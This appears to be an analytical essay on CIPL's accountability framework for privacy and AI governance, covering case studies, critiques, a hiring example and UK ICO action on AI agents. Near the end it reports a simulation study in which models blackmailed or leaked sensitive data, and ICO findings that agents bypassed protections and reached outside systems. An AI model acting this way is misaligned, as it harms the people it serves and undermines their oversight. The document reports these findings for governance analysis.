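The approach depends on identifying which companies are well-meaning, and CIPL has offered accountability programmes as a signal of this. Complaints are one of the few ways a regulator can learn that a company with an impressive programme is treating people badly. Thomas would still use complaints as a source of intelligence but fully investigate fewer of them.

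### The mapping study of 2019 and 2020

Bellamy, CIPL's president, admitted that regulators had seen little proof of accountability in practice. "Companies talk about it, but no one has shown it," Bellamy said in IAPP's *The age of accountability*. In September 2019 CIPL began a study to provide examples. It approached its members and worked for six months with organisations that had mature privacy programmes, comparing their practices with the seven elements.

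The resulting report appeared in June 2020 and contained 46 case studies from 17 organisations. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Releases Report on Effective Data Privacy Accountability* (2020) lists the participants, who included Google, Twitter, Mastercard, Boeing, Novartis, BNP Paribas, a Dutch university and two small or medium-sized firms. Bellamy now said there had been "no formal consensus, nor consistent evidence" of what accountability meant in practice, which is hard to reconcile with CIPL's claim two years earlier that the concept was well understood around the world.

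CIPL's short summary, *What Good and Effective Data Privacy Accountability Looks Like*, includes some concrete examples. One organisation makes its business units responsible for the privacy programme and keeps a register of privacy risks. Senior people in the business own these risks and report regularly on 25 performance indicators, and their reports feed into the annual privacy plan. The chief executive of another organisation made privacy the top priority for all employees in 2020 and told some teams to spend at least 30% of their annual resources on it.

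These cases show that large organisations in different industries can put the seven elements into practice, and they give other privacy officers examples to copy. The two smaller firms in the study provide weaker support for CIPL's conclusion that accountability suits organisations of every size. The study also brought the framework some attention. CIPL's *Getting Practical on Organizational Accountability* (2020) quotes Christine Wilson, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, who recommended that companies evaluate their programmes against the wheel.

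The study could not show that accountability reduces harm. CIPL chose organisations with mature programmes and set out to collect what it called "success stories", so failures were unlikely to appear. It did not compare these organisations with similar ones that lacked such programmes. The evidence for fewer and cheaper data breaches and shorter delays in sales came from the participants themselves.

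Regulators found more mixed results in a joint sweep by members of the Global Privacy Enforcement Network. They concluded that some organisations understood accountability well and many were building parts of it, but that key areas needed better implementation, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *GPEN and National DPAs Publish Sweep Results on Privacy Accountability*.

### Symbols of compliance

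Mature programmes may also mislead the people who inspect them. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and studied the products and the industry's literature. Waldman concluded that trainings, audits and paper trails were replacing real protection.

The process begins with laws that are vague and concerned with procedure. Companies and their suppliers work out what the laws mean in practice, often with the company's own legal risk in mind. They then produce evidence that fits this interpretation, and regulators come to accept the evidence as compliance. Waldman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law is supposed to govern end up shaping its meaning. Interviews of this kind can show how the substitution happens, but not how common it is. In *Privacy, Practice,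 and Performance*, Waldman extended the argument to impact assessments and internal compliance programmes, which had become so habitual that regulators and companies no longer considered other ways of protecting privacy.

The criticism applies to CIPL's framework, since a company can produce a document for each of the seven elements. CIPL had answered an earlier form of it in the 2019 questions and answers. It wrote that accountability is not self-regulation or a "free pass" to use data. Where the law requires accountability, a company without a demonstrable programme is in violation even if nothing else has gone wrong. CIPL also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, whose settlements can oblige companies to run privacy programmes and undergo periodic audits.

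This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accountability means leaving companies alone, but it does not fully answer Waldman's objection. If having no programme is the violation, a company has every reason to create one that looks complete, and audits are among the symbols that Waldman distrusts. CIPL's stronger point is that a company must be able to show that its programme exists and is effective, but this protects people only if someone tests the claim. The article *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) similarly concluded that a focus on risk can move data protection away from box-ticking and towards people's actual rights, if companies and regulators handle it properly.

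## Applying the framework to AI, 2018 to 2026

CIPL published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Tension*, in October 2018, three months after the seven-element framework. Data protection law requires an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to use no more than it needs, but machine learning often works better with more data and can reveal uses for it that nobody planned. Two further reports followed in early 2020, and CIPL also answered government consultations on AI in Brazil, the EU, the UK and the United States. Since then, CIPL has maintained that companies can govern AI with the programme they already use for privacy. CIPL (2025) says the framework "can equally be used in the AI context".

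CIPL's *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that laws state outcomes, such as fairness and accuracy, and leave the method to the company. Demonstrable accountability would be a central requirement. Regulators would work with companies as the technology developed, and reserve enforcement for "repeated, serious and negligent breaches that cause real harm".

CIPL also wanted the law to judge each use of AI separately. The same algorithm, k-nearest neighbours, can recommend clothing or predict heart attacks, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. CIPL therefore opposed fixed lists of high-risk systems and wanted companies to be able to rebut any presumption that a use was high risk. CIPL is right that context matters, but the company would usually be the first to judge the risk of its own product.

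The recommendations carry over the "licence to operate" incentive and suggest making AI accountability a condition for winning public contracts. CIPL also asked regulators to interpret data protection principles more flexibly, for example by treating the training of an algorithm as a separate purpose, which would allow broader data collection. Its best argument is that a developer may need data on ethnicity or health to make sure that a model does not discriminate, and current law may not give it sufficient grounds to use them. But the flexibility CIPL wanted extends well beyond bias testing, and much of the protection offered in return would come from the company's own programme, so the case for it depends on the evidence that such programmes work.

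### The study of 20 organisations

An annex to the recommendations lists AI practices under each of the seven elements. CIPL's *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024) expands the list and adds 37 case studies, most of them anonymous. CIPL selected 20 organisations that had, in its view, shown a commitment to accountable and ethical AI. It interviewed each of them, read public documents and others the organisations supplied, and sorted its findings under the seven elements. The participants included IBM, Mastercard, AstraZeneca and Vodafone, as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are CIPL members.

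Most participants were adapting existing compliance programmes, and many saw the privacy team as the natural place to start because it already knew how to run impact assessments. They tended to set common standards centrally and let each business unit apply them. Almost all had trouble agreeing on what counted as AI, and a programme covers only the tools that meet its definition.

| Element | A practice reported to CIPL |
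|---|---|
| Leadership and oversight | A drug company's AI board has two chairs, one from research and development and one from the company's AI team |
| Risk assessment | A chatbot asks employees 11 questions about a planned use of AI and directs them to further steps |
| Policies and procedures | Many organisations rewrote their supplier contracts to reflect their AI principles |
| Transparency | A web platform's users can see why they received an advertisement and change their settings |
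| Training and awareness | Employees who skip mandatory AI ethics training may lose out on bonuses, pay rises and promotions |
| Monitoring and verification | Volunteers in a telecoms company's business units check that risk assessments are complete |
| Response and enforcement | One organisation automatically gives AI-related complaints high priority |

CIPL rarely reports what came of these activities. In one exception, early research showed that a company's planned virtual backgrounds for video calls worked poorly for certain hair textures and styles, so the company delayed the release and retrained the model on more representative data. CIPL gives no figures for how much better the new version performed.

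Most participants had chosen to start with an internal ethics board and leave outside review until later. They told CIPL that insiders understood the business and could speak frankly without exposing trade secrets, and that an internal board gave the company more control. These are sensible reasons, but the company's control over the board is also a reason for outsiders to want outside review.

CIPL's first stated aim was to provide "concrete empirical evidence" that accountability-based governance is demonstrable, enforceable and effective. The case studies show that companies can describe and document such programmes. They provide little evidence about enforcement, because most participants had not yet faced a regulator's inquiry into their AI practices. They also do not establish that the programmes are effective, because the organisations described their own work and CIPL neither measured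 outcomes nor compared participants with other companies. Its 2020 privacy study had the same weaknesses. CIPL acknowledged that there was little agreement on how to measure whether an AI programme works.

### An illustrative example: screening job applicants

One participant in the study used an AI tool to filter CVs. The human resources team that used the tool also carried out the initial risk assessment and audited the results. The hypothetical example below follows a retailer that buys a similar tool from a supplier and applies all seven elements.

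The retailer first puts its head of recruitment in charge of the tool and gives an AI committee the power to block it. The committee's minutes and the written job description are evidence of **leadership and oversight**. The team then carries out a **risk assessment**, which considers who could lose out, such as applicants with career gaps, and how likely and serious the harm would be. If the risk is still high after safeguards, the committee decides whether to go ahead. The evidence for this step is a dated assessment and a record of what the retailer changed because of it.

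Under **policies and procedures**, the retailer forbids rejecting anyone on the tool's score alone, and its contract requires the supplier to share test results and give notice of updates. For **transparency**, the retailer tells applicants that software ranks them and how to request a human review of the decision. Any applicant can check whether it does this. In **training**, recruiters learn when to overrule the tool. The retailer could log how often they do so to see whether they exercise any judgement.

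**Monitoring** is where the design of the test matters most. The participant in CIPL's study checked whether the tool picked the CVs that a human team would have picked. A tool that had learned the recruiters' prejudices would pass this test, so the retailer also compares results between groups. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. The retailer has to explain this gap, although it does not prove discrimination, since the applicants may differ in relevant ways. The retailer keeps the results as evidence, with the date and the version of the tool. It could also look for a supplier with independent certification. BBB National Programs, a US self-regulatory body that took part in the study, published a baseline for certifying hiring tools in 2023.

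Finally, under **response and enforcement**, a rejected applicant complains and a recruiter reviews the application afresh. If the tool was at fault, the retailer corrects the decision, suspends the tool and looks for other people affected by the same fault. The complaint file and the corrected decisions record all this.

Most of the retailer's file would show that employees followed the steps. Only the shortlisting rates and the corrected decisions would show what happened to applicants. CIPL's lists of practices include fairness testing, but as an example rather than a mandatory standard, so a company could address all seven elements without producing those figures.

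### What AI adds to a privacy programme

The retailer could treat an applicant unfairly even if it collected the CV lawfully, stored it securely and kept it accurate. An AI programme therefore has to cover harms that can occur without misuse of personal data, including discrimination, misinformation and copyright infringement. It also has to cover harms to groups as well as individuals. Some participants in the 2024 study drew on human rights assessments to do this. CIPL noted that privacy teams may lack the expertise to handle all these subjects alone.

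AI systems can also become less accurate after release, because the supplier may update the model or the applicants may come to differ from the people in the training data. An assessment made before launch then goes out of date. Several participants kept a central inventory of their AI systems that alerted teams when the next assessment was due, and many required a new assessment for each new use.

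The third difficulty is that one company usually builds the system and another uses it. Privacy law has long dealt with outside contractors, as in PIPEDA's rule on third-party processing. But an AI supplier does more than handle data on instructions, because its design choices help determine the result. CIPL proposed in 2023 that liability should fall mainly on the party "most closely associated with generating the harm". A developer might be liable if it tested a system too little or misled customers about its abilities. A customer might be liable if it used the system in a way the developer had warned against, and in the hiring example both companies could be liable.

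### The 2025 report on agentic AI

These problems grow when a system can act on its own. CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) covers systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It deals mainly with their use between businesses and leaves consumer uses for later work. HCLTech, Salesforce and Workday, which sell such systems, supported the report and contributed ideas to it. Nine of its 16 case studies are about these companies.

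CIPL defines an agentic system by four capabilities:

- Autonomy: the system performs tasks without constant supervision, such as trading to keep an investment portfolio within set limits.
- Adaptability: it adjusts to changing conditions as it works. A teaching application, for instance, can change a lesson when students struggle.
- Learning: it uses experience to improve later decisions, as when a bank's system picks up new patterns of fraud.
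- Orchestration: it coordinates several agents, for example those that handle purchasing, stock and transport in a supply chain.

The last capability separates an agentic system from a single AI agent, which does a narrower task within set limits. CIPL thinks many of the most serious risks arise when agents interact, because one agent's mistake can set off a series of actions by others.

CIPL based the division of roles on what each company can control and see. The developer controls how the system is designed and trained, so it should test the system, simulate attacks on it, and tell customers what it can and cannot do. The deployer, the company that uses the system, controls its configuration and can see its daily operation and the underlying data, so it should limit what the agents can access and monitor what they do. Contracts and regulators' guidance would settle the details. CIPL left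 open whether accountability should lie with the party closest to the harm, the position it had favoured for liability two years earlier.

CIPL divides human oversight of AI agents into three phases. Before deployment, people set and test limits on the data an agent may use and the decisions it may make. While the agent is in use, a person reviews risky decisions. Afterwards, the company monitors the agent's behaviour and uses the results to improve the system. CIPL also recommends a "kill switch" and a unique digital identity for each agent, so that the company can trace an action to the agent that took it. Oversight should be proportionate to the risk, but CIPL does not define graded levels of oversight or say how many decisions a person should review. It warns that too much oversight could undermine the autonomy that makes agents useful. This is the central difficulty in applying the framework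 to agents, since companies buy them partly to reduce the human attention that the framework depends on.

CIPL's proposals on redress are less developed. It recognises that people may not know which company to ask when they want to see, correct or erase their data, and that erasing data may impair a model. It suggests clear notices and a feedback channel through which customers could say, for instance, that they would have liked a human to review a decision. In 2023 CIPL had called for a right to contest AI decisions and a requirement for human review. Those measures would do more to help someone wrongly turned down by an agent.

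CIPL advises companies to secure the commitment of senior leaders, agree on terms, adapt their existing governance, and train their staff. It also advises them to start with low-risk tasks, expand from there, and treat good governance as a long-term investment. It says regulators should base obligations on the risk of each use, review companies' frameworks with them, and support common standards and certification. It also wants regulators to offer supervised trials, fund research and open tools, and bring companies, academics and civil society together. Starting with low-risk tasks is the most useful of these suggestions, because it lets a company find weaknesses while the consequences of mistakes are still small.

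The report is inconsistent about how far companies can trust agents. In a passage on cybersecurity, CIPL claims that individual agents, unlike humans, will consistently follow set protocols and "behave in a predictable manner". Elsewhere it cites a study using simulations in which 16 leading models pursued goals their users had not intended, with some resorting to blackmail or leaking sensitive information. CIPL notes that the study found no evidence of this in real deployments.

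### Legal duty and technical evidence

By October 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about incidents in recent tests and deployments, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO said that in some cases AI agents had bypassed protections, and some had reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

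The ICO also announced that, after two years of scrutiny, ten AI developers had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. The changes included clearer information for the public and tougher checks on safeguards. The ten included Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had all taken part in CIPL's 2024 study as examples of good practice. This shows that a regulator could still obtain improvements from companies CIPL had held up as models, though it does not prove that their programmes had failed.

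The ICO had explained its view of responsibility in more detail in January, in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI. It accepted that developers and deployers do not fully control how these systems behave, but said they remain responsible because they control whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. The ICO and CIPL agree on that but differ on how freely agents may use data. CIPL wants the law to let companies define their purposes broadly enough for a system's functions to evolve. The ICO sees a risk that companies will define purposes too broadly, and says they should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

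If the retailer in the hiring example replaced its screening tool with an agent, it would normally have to answer for the decisions about applicants, but it and the agent's supplier would each have only part of the evidence needed to explain a rejection. The supplier might hold the test results and know how the model was trained, though if it had built its product on another company's model, it might not know everything either. The retailer would have the applications and the outcomes, which the supplier might never see.

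A contract can require the supplier to hand over logs and test results, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to insist on this. Organisations in the 2024 study told CIPL that suppliers varied in their readiness to meet accountability standards, particularly on transparency. The ICO says suppliers are themselves responsible for governing their systems properly before sale and making sure they suit the customer. It also doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents and suggests they may need other agents to supervise them, though the supervising agents would need checking too.

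The UK is still developing its rules on this. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO had asked for evidence on matters including logging and which company counts as the controller. The evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.
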